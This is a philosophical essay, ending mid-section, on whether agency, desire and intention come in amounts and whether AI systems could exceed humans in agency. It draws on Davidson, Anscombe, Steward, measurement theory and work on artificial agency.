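# Can Agency Be Exceeded? Whether agency, desires and intentions come in amounts

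## The claim, its terms, and what "a million times more" requires

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to just moving or being moved. A person exercises it by walking down a staircase, but not by falling down one. An agent is a thing that has this capacity. Philosophers agree that adult humans are agents, but argue about infants, insects, companies and, lately, computer programs. A less familiar question is whether agency comes in amounts. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) say fairly often that a machine could be a million times more intelligent than a human. It is much harder to say what would make a machine a million times more "agentic". A machine might have agency, desires and intentions in far greater amounts than a person does. Or these might be conditions that a thing either meets or doesn't, as a number is either prime or not, in which case there would be no amount to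 multiply by a million.

Claims about large multiples of intelligence are easy to find. The futurist Ray Kurzweil forecasts a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045, as PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports, and The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes a line from his latest book about extending human minds "many millions-fold" by the same year. He is describing people who merge with machines. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) dates to 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, doubted that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". In the same post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length, he hoped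 for a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment". He used a multiple for intelligence but only "greater" for agency. One post is little evidence of how people talk in general, but the difference matters because we can call one amount greater than another if we can rank them, while calling it 1000 times greater also requires a way to measure them.

### Action, desire and intention

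The difference between acting and merely moving is easiest to see in pairs of cases. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), the philosopher Hong Yu Wong contrasts raising a hand to greet someone with a hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, and a deliberate kick with the kick a doctor gets by tapping the knee. There is a similar difference in thinking, between reasoning one's way to a solution and having it turn up while one's mind wanders.

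Wong separates the question of whether some behaviour is an action from the question of whether the system producing it is an agent. The question about the system comes first, because a system that cannot act has no actions to distinguish from its mere movements. Wong thinks philosophers have mostly skipped this question because they used healthy adult humans as their examples, and nobody doubted that those were agents. The dispute about amounts of agency is about systems. A person who performs a thousand actions in a day is busier than one who performs ten, but it would be odd to call her a hundred times more of an agent for that reason.

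The usual explanation of what makes a movement an action is the belief-desire model, which goes back to Aristotle and Hume and was given its modern form by Donald Davidson in 1963. In this model, a desire is a state that sets an aim and disposes whoever has it to bring that aim about, and a belief is a state that represents how things are. If someone wants tea and believes that pressing the switch will boil the kettle, the desire and belief together give her a reason to press it. If they cause her to press it, she does so intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the causal version of this model the standard theory.

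One complication for the theory is that people do many things they do not intend. If you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar, Davidson would say that you did alert the burglar, because the event that alerted him was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". Another complication is that the desire and belief must cause the movement in the right way. In Davidson's best-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand goes slack. His desire and belief caused the movement that they would justify, but he did not let go on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks these deviant causal chains as the most serious problem for the standard theory.

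An intention is a commitment to do something, which settles what to do and guides later planning. Most philosophers of action, many of them influenced by Michael Bratman's 1987 work on planning, now reject Davidson's early view that an intention is just a suitable desire paired with a suitable belief. They reject it because a person can want to go to a concert tonight and also want to stay at home without being confused, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Once she intends to go, she stops weighing the options and starts working out which train to take. Her intention continues to guide her planning even during the hours when her desire for the concert has faded and staying at home appeals to her.

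On the standard theory, a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. This is a yes-or-no definition, but agency could still come in amounts, because the parts of the organisation may vary widely in quality from one being to another, and a yes-or-no definition may set a threshold on something continuous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses critics who deny that anyone can explain action by assembling simpler components.

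Some theories of agency require less than the standard theory, and others require more. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises three forms of agency that the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished at a symposium held by the Canadian research consortium IVADO in May 2026. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency, the form the belief-desire model describes, adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the capacity to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and to revise them in light of reasons. Sebo calls these levels, but a being that moves from minimal to intentional agency gains new kinds of state, not a greater amount of what it already had.

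### Four things that "more agentic" can mean

People disagree about whether agency can increase partly because "more agentic" has at least four meanings, and they switch between them without saying so.

It can mean being an agent more fully. In this sense, someone might call an adult more of an agent than a newborn, or a dog more of an agent than a thermostat. Bratman's phrase "full-blown agency" suggests this reading, since agency that can be full-blown can presumably also be less than full-blown. Researchers who write about the "increasing agency" of AI systems often seem to mean this too.

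It can also mean acting more skilfully. An experienced surgeon makes fewer errors than a student and recovers from them better, but the student is no less an agent. Alfred Mele relies on something like this distinction when he defends the standard theory against critics who say it leaves out the best of human action. In his view, a theory of agency explains what it is to perform an intentional action, while self-control, autonomy and wholeheartedness are refinements. An agent whose participation in her own action is defective still participates in it.

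Another meaning is having more power, that is, being able to bring about more. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that let its Claude model move a cursor and click buttons on a user's screen. Scientific American cited it as an example of AI tools becoming "more agentic". The feature let the model affect more things. Wang's pairing of "agency" with "empowerment" also fits this meaning.

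People also use "high-agency" as a compliment. In start-ups and self-help books, it describes the temperament of someone who does not wait for permission, looks for ways around obstacles and sends awkward emails without delay. Most people who lack this temperament are still agents, which is why it makes sense to urge them to acquire it.

These can change separately in a single life. An office clerk might become more skilful at her job by taking a course, gain power through a promotion, and become high-agency after reading a book or going through a crisis. She was an agent throughout, and it is not obvious that any of these changes made her one more fully.

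The power sense is the one in which "a million times more" can be plainly true. A fit adult can sustain roughly 100 watts of physical work, while the operator of a one-gigawatt power station controls ten million times as much. If "agentic" means "powerful", some people are already millions of times more agentic than their neighbours, and machines could obviously go further. But nobody would conclude that the operator is ten million times as much an agent as a neighbour, so the claim in this sense doesn't resolve the puzzle, which is about being more fully an agent.

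### The argument against exceeding agency, and the argument for it

The case that machines could not exceed people in agency can take the form of five steps.

1. One thing can be a million times more F than another only if F has a ratio scale, which is a scale with a true zero and a unit.
2. Being an agent, having a desire and having an intention are conditions that a thing either meets or fails.
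3. Humans meet these conditions.
4. So nothing can be a million times more an agent than a human is.
5. So agency is not something in which machines could overtake people.

The idea in step 2 is the categorical view that a thing either is an agent or is not. This directly opposes the graded view, on which things can be agents to a greater or lesser degree. Between the two is a threshold view, on which agency is all-or-nothing but depends on abilities that vary in degree.

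The opposing argument is shorter.

1. Agency consists of abilities, such as the abilities to plan, to monitor one's own progress and to learn from mistakes.
2. Training and design can raise abilities past the human level.
3. So machines could exceed people in agency.

This is the capability view, and it comes naturally to engineers. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) hold something close to its first premise. They describe agents by how far each has developed seven capacities, but they doubt that anyone could rank the results on a single scale. The second premise is hard to deny for at least some abilities, since chess programs have for decades planned better at chess than any human.

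Both arguments could be sound if they used "agency" in different senses. Someone might grant that machines will come to plan and learn better than people, but insist that this only shows they will act more skilfully, not whether they will be more fully agents. A defender of the capability view can reply that once you have listed the abilities and how good they are, nothing called "being an agent" remains for the categorical view to be about. The disagreement therefore depends on the word "consists" in the first premise. If agency is nothing over and above a set of abilities, improvements in the abilities are improvements in agency. If the abilities merely qualify a thing as an agent, further improvement may add nothing to its agency, just as a student who scores 95 where the pass mark is 50 is no more a graduate than one who scores 50.

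### Why only a ratio scale supports "a million times"

Step 1 of the first argument, the claim that "a million times more" needs a ratio scale, is the least controversial of the five. It relies on a classification of scales that the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out in 1946. He sorted scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information in them.

An ordinal scale records only order. A textbook example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks one mineral above another if the first can scratch the second, and gives talc a 1 and diamond a 10. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. If geologists had given diamond 1,000,000 instead, its number would be a million times talc's, but diamond would be no harder than it is now.

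An interval scale also records the distances between things, but its zero is set by convention. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example. Ratios on such a scale depend on the unit. A day at 20 °C has twice the Celsius temperature of a day at 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of only 1.36. The ratio changes because the conversion (F = 1.8 × C + 32) adds 32 to both temperatures after multiplying. Ratios of differences stay the same, so a rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C in either unit. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, concludes more generally that science has little use for observational statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

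A ratio scale has a zero that means "none of the quantity", and only its unit is a matter of choice. Converting lengths from metres to feet multiplies them all by the same number, which leaves their ratios unchanged. The kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, is a ratio scale for temperature. On that scale the two days are at 293.15 and 283.15 kelvins, so the warmer day is about 3.5 per cent hotter, not twice as hot.

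Representational measurement theory is the modern way to show that a property has a ratio scale. Euclid already had the idea of one magnitude measuring another by whole multiples, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts. The modern theory works out when numbers can represent the relations among things. In the classic case, it requires a way of ordering amounts and a way of adding them. Rods have both, because you can lay two side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a rod that combines them. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A must be longer than C. Adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison must not reverse it. And enough copies of the shortest rod, laid end to end, must eventually be longer than the longest one. Given these conditions and a few technical ones, a theorem shows that numbers can be assigned to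 the rods so that longer rods get larger numbers and the number for a combined rod is the sum of the numbers for its parts. These numbers are fixed except for the choice of unit.

So "A is a million times as long as B" means that A is as long as a million copies of B laid end to end.

There is no obvious way to add two agents together, as we add two lengths by laying objects end to end. A team of two people might be two agents or one group agent, but either way it doesn't look like one agent with double the agency. If each copy of a program is an agent, a million copies would be a million agents. Counting has a ratio scale, so "a million times as many agents" makes sense. But that describes the size of a population, and the original claim was about how much of an agent one thing could be.

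This failure is not decisive, because physical addition is not the only route to a ratio scale. Pouring two cups of water together doesn't make a denser liquid, but density has a ratio scale because it is mass divided by volume, and each of those has one. Narens and Luce (1986) survey results for structures in which combining things does not amount to adding numbers. They report that, excluding structures with too few symmetries and scales that leave too much freedom in the numbers, measurement onto the real numbers allows only three types of scale: ratio, interval and one in between. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* includes a table that lists loudness and brightness under ratio scales. Stevens got such numbers by asking people to judge how many times louder one tone was than another. A psychologist could ask people to make the same kind of judgment about agency, and they would probably give numbers.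 The psychologist would need a further argument to show that the numbers measured agency rather than people's impression of it.

A property that could once only be ranked can later gain a ratio scale. The scratch test only orders minerals, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, the later methods of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, which press a hard point into the material, allow a ratio scale of hardness. On such scales diamond is roughly four times as hard as corundum, its neighbour on the Mohs scale. So the present lack of a ratio scale for agency does not show that one is impossible, and several researchers have proposed formal measures. However, any new measure might not capture the original property. Most people accept that resisting a scratch and resisting a dent are similar enough to count as the same property, but agency has no test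 as settled as the scratch test to compare a new measure with.

"A million times more intelligent" is not much easier to make sense of than "a million times more agentic". Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. A score of zero would not mean no intelligence, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores as interval, with a question mark on the entry for standard scores. The most charitable reading of "a million times more intelligent" is probably that it refers to speed or computing power, which do have ratio scales. Signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain, and a mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would get through a year of thinking in about half a minute. But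 a bad chess player who thinks a million times faster may play many more games without playing any better. Someone could equally use speed as grounds for calling a machine a million times more agentic.

The more careful definitions of superintelligence don't use multiples. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that could surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. "Outperform" and "surpass" require an order, but not a true zero or a unit.

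### Open and closed scales

Whether a property has a maximum is a separate question from whether it has a ratio scale. The linguists Christopher Kennedy and Louise McNally (2005) showed that much of how adjectives behave depends on whether their scales have endpoints. "Tall" has an open scale. There is no greatest possible height, so "completely tall" sounds wrong. A million times the height of a 1.7-metre person is 1,700 kilometres, which is a coherent height even though no person could be that tall.

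"Full" has a closed scale, and "completely full" sounds fine. Fullness supports ratios, since a full glass is twice as full as a half-full one and a million times as full as one that holds a millionth of its capacity. But nothing can be fuller than a full glass. If agency also had a closed scale and humans were at the top of it, a machine could match them but never exceed them, even though lesser agents would have measurably less agency. This argument doesn't rely on the categorical view, but it assumes that humans are at the top, which ordinary failures of self-control make hard to believe.

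"Prime number" has no scale of either kind. Seven and 7,919 are both prime, and neither is more prime than the other, so it makes no sense to call a number "a million times more prime than seven." For the categorical view to be right, agency must work the same way.

| Property | Can one thing have more of it than another? | Does "twice as much" have a meaning? | Can anything go beyond a thing that has it? |
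|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Yes | Yes | Yes, by any multiple |
| Fullness | Yes | Yes | Not beyond a full one |
| Hardness, known only by scratching | Yes | No | Yes, by no definite multiple |
| Being prime | No | No | No |

Kennedy and McNally's work also brings out a weakness in the wording of step 2, that being an agent is a condition a thing "meets or fails". Any dirt at all makes a shirt dirty, so being dirty is a condition that a shirt meets or fails, yet one shirt can be much dirtier than another. The scale has a minimum but no maximum. Likewise, a person either owes money or does not, but one debtor can owe a million times what another owes. So a clear line between agents and non-agents would not show that all agents are agents to the same degree. Step 2 has to include the categorical view's further claim that there are no amounts of agency beyond the line, and that claim needs its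 own defence.

### Order without ratio

The most important example for the first argument is hardness as judged by the scratch test. If that were our only test, we would know that diamond is harder than quartz, but no one could say how many times harder, or even make sense of the question. So one thing can overtake another in a property that has more and less but no ratios. Patience and tact are plausibly like this. A woman can become more tactful than her teacher even though there is no unit of tact.

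So even if nothing could be a million times more an agent than a human (step 4), it does not follow that machines could not overtake people in agency (step 5). Step 4 would be true if agency had no ratio scale, even if step 2 were false. Step 5 requires either the stronger claim that agents cannot be ranked as agents at all, or that humans are already at a maximum.

Greta Timaite and Castelle reject the idea that agency is a quantity, but they don't treat it as all-or-nothing either. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), they call the claim that the agency of AI models is increasing "nonsensical". They cite the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". Ahearn objected to talk of "no" agency as well as "more" and "less", so she was not proposing the categorical view. Timaite and Castelle defend an account in which agency is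 a status that people attribute to one another and to things, and it can vary with the observer and the setting. Two people can talk to the same chatbot and disagree about whether it is an agent without either having misread some inner property of the machine. This account is as incompatible with step 2 as it is with the capability view. The attributions can still be counted, though, and Timaite and Castelle accept that people have increasingly ascribed agency to language models as the models have spread.

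## Arguments that being an agent is all-or-nothing

Step 2 of the argument against exceeding agency requires that a line separate agents from everything else, and that all agents be agents to the same degree. Philosophers have offered many arguments for such a line, usually to explain what separates an action from a mere event, or a thinking creature from a mindless one. Few were asking whether agency comes in amounts, so anyone defending step 2 has to use arguments made for another purpose and check whether they support both parts of the step.

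### Davidson's test for action

In "Agency", a 1971 essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson tries to say which events in a person's life are things he does and which merely happen to him. His example is a man who wakes to the sound of a violin, dozes, gets up, shaves, goes downstairs, stumbles on the edge of a rug and spills his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. Grammar doesn't distinguish the actions from the other events. "He shaved" and "he stumbled" have the same form, but normally only the shaving is an action, and even a stumble can be deliberate.

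"He spilled the coffee" can be true in three different situations. The man may tip out his cup because he wants to spill the coffee, he may tip it out on purpose while believing that it holds tea, or someone may jiggle his hand. The spill is his action in the first two cases but not in the third. In the second case he did not intend to spill coffee, so an action of spilling coffee cannot require that intention, as a set of lecture slides called *Philosophical Theories of Action* points out. But he did intend to empty the cup, and emptying the cup and spilling the coffee were the same event, just as turning on the light and alerting the burglar were. Davidson therefore proposes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally.

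The test also works for other mistakes. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, but misreading is a way of reading, and the reader meant to read the sign. A naval officer who presses a button to torpedo the Bismarck, believing it is the Tirpitz, is still the agent of sinking the Bismarck. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent.

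Someone could build an argument for step 2 on this test:

1. A person is the agent of an event if and only if the event is intentional under at least one description.
2. Every event either has such a description or lacks one.
3. So a person either is the agent of an event or is not, and cannot be its agent to some extent.
4. A thing is an agent if it is the agent of any event at all.
5. So a thing either is an agent or is not.

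Only the first premise is close to Davidson's own wording, but his Hamlet example supports the third. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although they are the same man. Whether the killing is intentional depends on how we describe it, but whether Hamlet is its agent does not. He is its agent if the killing is intentional under at least one description, and more such descriptions would not make him more of an agent.

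Davidson's essay also gives a reason to doubt that bigger effects mean more agency. A queen moves her hand, empties a vial into the king's ear and kills him. On Davidson's account she performed one action, the movement of her hand. It doesn't grow as the poison spreads, though we can describe it by more and more of its effects. "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature", he writes. In a note added in 1979, he conceded that the sentence is misleading out of context, but he still held that moving the earth would be no more than moving one's body. If he is right, an operator who pulls a lever and blacks out a city has not performed a larger action than one who pulls the same lever while the power is off, although there are more true descriptions of what the first operator did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions other philosophers who think that a movement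 can "generate" further actions distinct from it. On their view the queen performed several actions, but it is hard to see why that would make her more fully the agent of any of them.

A critic should challenge the second premise. Davidson calls dozing a possible borderline case, and there are others, such as drumming one's fingers during a meeting. If these are partly intentional, a person could be partly the agent of an event. Davidson answers a related worry, that the concept of action must be hopelessly vague because we can't say whether, for example, knocking over a policeman is an action. He replies that the phrase tells us too little, and that the doubt disappears once we know whether the person lunged or tripped. This works for the policeman but less well for the finger-drumming, since we could know every detail of that and still be unsure. However, a defender of the premise can accept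 a blurred line, as long as she denies that, among clear cases of agents, some are more so than others.

*Agents and Their Actions* attacks the test more directly, arguing that some human actions are not intentional under any description and that there are inanimate agents. If so, the first premise is false, and perhaps an acid that dissolves a coin is the agent of the dissolving. Many more things would then count as agents, but this would not show that any agent is more of an agent than another.

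The main problem with using the argument to support step 2 is that its first three lines concern one person and one event, while the fourth moves from events to agents. The phrase "any event at all" in that fourth line sets only a minimum for being an agent. Someone who manages a single intentional kick and a general who plans a two-year campaign both meet it, which leaves open whether the general is more of an agent. Davidson never claimed to have settled this. In the introduction to the collection, he says that the request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered" in the essay.

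### Beliefs and desires come in large sets

In a 1982 essay on what makes an animal rational, Davidson turned from events to the creatures involved in them. He begins with a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

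Davidson was not so sure. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak and deny that it went up the oldest tree in sight, so for her these are two beliefs. It is hard to see what the dog could do to show which of them it had. It is also unclear how the dog could believe anything about a tree, as a tree, unless it also believed various general things, such as that trees grow, need soil and can burn. Davidson gives no fixed list of these beliefs, but he argues that a creature with almost none of them could not have thoughts about trees.

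The resulting position, which philosophers call holism about the mental, suggests this argument:

1. A belief has the content it has only because of its place among many other beliefs.
2. Desires and intentions depend on beliefs for their content too.
3. So nothing can have only one or two beliefs, desires or intentions.
4. Nothing can act intentionally without them.
5. So a creature either has a large set of these attitudes, and can act intentionally, or has none and cannot.

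This would rule out one obvious way of being slightly an agent, which is to have just one desire and one belief and be able to act on them. Davidson concluded that the difference between having some attitudes and having none is dramatic, although he allowed for borderline cases.

Davidson went further and argued that only creatures with a language have beliefs. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you are surprised. Being surprised involves recognising that your belief was false, which requires a grasp of the difference between what someone believes and what is so. Davidson thought that creatures could get this idea only by communicating with one another. *Communication and Rational Responsiveness* (2007) identifies two controversial premises: that a creature needs the concept of objectivity to have thoughts, and that it needs to communicate with another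 creature to have that concept. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove the second, and gave an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could see the direction of a distant object but not work out how far away it was, whereas someone free to move could work this out by taking a second bearing. He thought that another speaker gives us a second bearing on the world. The analogy is suggestive, but the argument for step 2 doesn't need it. A reader who thinks that dogs have beliefs can reject Davidson's claims about language and still accept that beliefs come in large sets.

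The more damaging objection is that "many" is a matter of degree. A creature might have relatively few beliefs, with enough connections between them to give its thoughts about food fairly definite content and its thoughts about trees hardly any. If content depends on how many connections there are, it could presumably be more or less definite, and so could the creature's ability to act for reasons. Children do somehow go from having no beliefs to having many, and the best-known arguments for degrees of agency start from this change.

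Davidson replied to something like this in a later essay. He said that we have ways of describing nature as mindless, and a way of describing thought and intentional action, but no suitable vocabulary for what comes in between. He suspected that it might be impossible to devise one. When we talk about the "intentions" of a simple animal, we use words that fit adults because we have no others. But this shows only that we lack words for the middle. Different kinds of scale existed before Stevens, even though people had no good vocabulary for them.

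Davidson is closer to the categorical view on whether all rational creatures are equally rational. He says that to be a rational animal is just to have attitudes such as belief and desire, however confused, absurd or contradictory they are. By that definition, a person with severe delusions is as much a rational animal as a professor of logic. This equality follows from his definition, not from his holism. Holism may require a creature to have many beliefs, but one creature's beliefs could still be more numerous or better connected than another's. Davidson also thought that a creature must be consistent to a certain degree to have beliefs at all, so his position is probably nearer to a threshold view than to the pure categorical view. He did not discuss whether something could be more of an agent than a human being, and he declined to decide whether computers' origins are all that keeps them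 from being rational.

### Rational agency as a form of life

Davidson took reasons to be causes of action, but G. E. M. Anscombe explained intentional action differently. In her 1957 book on intention, she says that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. For example, a man moves his arm up and down at a pump to pump water, pumps the water to refill a house's supply, and refills the supply to poison the people who live there. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is already doing, and Davidson credits Anscombe with stating clearly that one action can have many descriptions. The question would not apply if the man said "I didn't know I was doing that", but it would still apply if he said "For no particular reason".

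On this account, intentional action is movement with a certain order, rather than movement plus a separate ingredient that comes before it. The agent does one thing for the sake of another, and knows that order without having to watch himself.

The contemporary philosopher Matthew Boyle uses a related idea to criticize what he calls additive theories of rationality. In these theories, people perceive and want things much as other animals do, and have a separate ability to reflect on what they perceive and want. Sebo's description of rational agency, which adds reflection to beliefs and desires, at least sounds additive. Boyle objects that if the animal part of us works just as it would without reason, reasoning can only push on it from outside, much as a rider pushes on a horse. It is then hard to explain how the two interact, and why they make up one agent instead of a thinker attached to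 an animal. He thinks the ability to reason changes what perceiving and wanting are. For example, a woman who wants to go to a concert already sees something good about going, and could be asked why she wants to go.

The argument from this to a conclusion about amounts would go roughly as follows:

1. If rational agency were animal agency with something added, a rational agent could have more agency than another animal by having the addition.
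2. Rational agency is not animal agency with something added. It is a different way of being an agent.
3. A difference between two ways of being an agent is not a difference in amount.
4. So a rational agent does not have more agency than another animal.

Critics of Boyle's position reply that people and other animals have too much in common. When a girl and her dog both see a ball, want it and run after it, the critics argue, the same explanation should cover both. If reason completely transforms the girl's wanting, it looks like a coincidence that the word "want" also fits the dog. Boyle can answer that two things can belong to one general kind without sharing a component. A square and an equilateral triangle are both polygons, but neither is a plain polygon with an extra part attached. Similarly, the girl and the dog both want the ball, but her wanting is not a plain wanting with reason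 added.

This answer makes the view defensible. But the view divides agents into two kinds, since the dog is still an agent, whereas step 2 requires a line between agents and everything else. The argument also doesn't settle how to treat differences among rational agents, who can be better or worse at acting for good reasons. A supporter of Boyle would probably say that someone who reasons badly is still fully a rational agent, just as a lame horse is still fully a horse. This is a claim that all rational agents are equally agents, and perhaps the best model for such a claim. However, it rests on a view about what it is to belong to a kind of living thing, and nobody knows how to apply that view to a machine, which doesn't belong to a species. Neither Anscombe nor Boyle was trying to show that a being of some further kind could not be more of an agent than we are.

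### What is up to the agent

Helen Steward draws the line another way in a 2012 book on free will, where she defines an agent as an entity that things can be up to. The philosopher van Lier adopts this definition in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* to ask whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, could be agents.

Van Lier wants a narrow definition of "agent" because the word adds little under the broad definitions used in computer science. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, for example, count anything that starts a change in its surroundings as an agent. Their example of a human being is Jan, and they accept that on this definition "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake". But we already have words such as "cause" and "force" for what Jan and the earthquake have in common. Van Lier thinks "agent" should mark the difference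 between them, which is that Jan seems to have some control over how he changes things.

Steward's idea can be put as an argument:

1. A thing is an agent if and only if something is up to it.
2. Something is up to a thing only if that thing settles it, so that it did not have to happen as it did.
3. Each thing either settles something or settles nothing.
4. So each thing either is an agent or is not.

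An agent can settle something even when its options are limited. As van Lier explains Steward's view, an animal must eat within a certain time, but it can still settle when it eats, which way it goes to find food and whether it eats quickly or slowly. Its nature and surroundings constrain its options, and van Lier adds that its personal history does too. These constraints make agents partly predictable. Borrowing a phrase from Edmund Husserl, van Lier calls their autonomy "indeterminate determinability", which means that an agent follows stable patterns but can always depart from them.

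The obvious objection is that nothing may be up to anyone. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before any animal existed, together with the laws of nature, already settled when each animal would eat. Steward replies that overwhelmingly many creatures seem to move themselves, so agents very likely exist and determinism is therefore likely false. Van Lier finds this convincing but notes that it rests on intuition and logic, with no conclusive empirical proof. Many philosophers would be surprised to see a conclusion about physics reached this way. Van Lier retreats to a weaker standard, on which it makes sense to call something an agent if things appear to be up to it. Because appearances differ from one observer to another, this standard makes the line between agents and non-agents less firm and moves the account towards the view that agency is something we attribute.

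Even if Steward's reply succeeds, the argument shows only that there is a sharp line between agents and non-agents. A being that settles something can settle a little or a lot, just as someone who owes money can owe a little or a lot. Van Lier says in a note that agents can have more or less control but must have some. Steward's account, as van Lier presents it, also allows that advanced agents such as humans can settle more of what they do, while the minimum for an agent is to settle how it does things. This ranks agents, which conflicts with step 2. It doesn't tell us how many times more agency one agent has than another, since nobody knows how to count the things a person settles. The ranking also leaves room for agents that settle more than humans do.

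Van Lier leaves open whether language models are agents. A model's output depends on calculated probabilities and an element of chance, which looks a little like departing from a stable pattern. But it is not clear that a model can decline to answer, or settle anything without a prompt. There is a similar doubt about laboratories in which an AI system designs chemical experiments and a robot carries them out. They work independently, but perhaps they only automate a longer stretch of routine. Van Lier reports that Steward doubts that people could create artificial agents, though her position doesn't exclude it. Neither claims that a machine that did settle things would have to stop at the human level.

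### Goals of one's own

People who doubt that machines are agents often give a simpler reason, which is that machines have no goals of their own. Suppose a company tells an AI system to reduce its delivery costs, and the system adopts the sub-goal of finding shorter routes. Shorter routes matter here because the company wants lower costs. Without that human aim, nothing would make a short route better than a long one. So the argument is:

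1. An agent has goals of its own.
2. The goals of an AI system, including any sub-goals it comes up with, have a point only because of what people want.
3. So an AI system is not an agent.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) defend a more exact version, using three conditions for autonomous agency that Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009. First, the system must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, which they call individuality. Second, this process must give rise to norms, so that things can go well or badly for the system by its own standards. Third, the system itself must regulate its interactions with its surroundings by those norms, so that it is the source of what it does.

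Their example of something that meets all three conditions is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water around it. Because it has to keep rebuilding itself, sugar is good for it and certain poisons are bad for it. It also swims towards the sugar under its own power. By contrast, when a nurse looks after a hospital patient, the care may serve the patient's goals perfectly, but the patient is not the one acting.

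According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. It doesn't maintain itself, since people and equipment do that for it. It doesn't set its own norms, since engineers train it to reduce a measure of error that they chose. Nothing is at stake for it in getting an answer right, and as evidence they say that it can identify its mistakes when asked but doesn't notice them otherwise. They were describing the chatbots of 2024, and newer models often correct themselves partway through an answer. But the claim that nothing is at stake doesn't depend on this evidence, because a model that corrects itself may still have nothing to lose by being wrong.

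The best objection is that human goals come from outside too. Evolution gave people hunger and fear, and parents and schools supplied many of their ambitions. If a goal that came from outside could not be one's own, hardly anyone would have goals of their own. The account in *Transforming Agency* suggests an answer, that a goal's origin doesn't determine whether it is one's own. A bacterium will fall apart without food, whatever its history. But engineers could reverse a language model's measure of error tomorrow, and start rewarding it for wrong answers, and nothing would have gone badly for the model.

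That difference is real, but the two sides disagree about whether it matters to agency. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models comfortably count as agents on a rival view, which treats the mind as a system for drawing inferences from representations of the world. When someone reads a forecast of rain and concludes that she should take an umbrella, only the inference matters on that view, and a model can make the same one. The answer also might not apply to future machines. If an engineer one day built a robot that had to find energy and repair itself to go on existing, the argument would give no reason to deny that the robot had goals of its own.

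All of this concerns whether machines have any agency, which is a separate question from whether agency can be exceeded. Someone could consistently think that agency is a quantity, that people have a good deal of it, bacteria have a little and today's machines have none, and that a future machine could in principle have more than people do. Someone who accepts the categorical view could also think that some machines are already agents, exactly as fully as people are.

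Barandiaran and Almendros don't deny that agency has degrees, and they say that language models meet the third condition to some extent. Models meet it better, on their account, when engineers equip them to work as "agents". The additions include external memory, methods for planning and for checking results, tools such as web browsers, and arrangements in which several models work together. But Barandiaran and Almendros hold that no amount of this would produce a genuine agent without individuality and norms.

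If someone added the claim of equality to their three conditions, the bacterium, which meets them, would oddly be as much an agent as any human being. Barandiaran and Almendros avoid saying this. They describe habits, and the nervous systems that support them, as a further level of organisation that comes closer to our experience of acting intentionally. A defender of step 2 could raise the entry requirement, perhaps to Davidson's large set of beliefs, to exclude bacteria. Or she could accept the result, and say that people differ from bacteria in intelligence, skill and power but not in how much they are agents. In that case no machine could exceed a person in agency, but only in the sense that all agents, including bacteria, are equally agents.

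## Arguments that agency comes in degrees

If defenders of the categorical view set the condition for agency high enough to exclude bacteria, they have to say when a growing child meets it. Defenders of the graded view do not have to pick a moment, because on their view a child becomes more of an agent as it grows.

### Children and lines of descent

The argument from gradual development uses this to support the graded view:

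1. A newborn is not an agent, and the adult it grows into is.
2. At no moment in between does the child change sharply from a non-agent into an agent.
3. If being an agent were all-or-nothing, there would be such a moment.
4. So being an agent comes in degrees.

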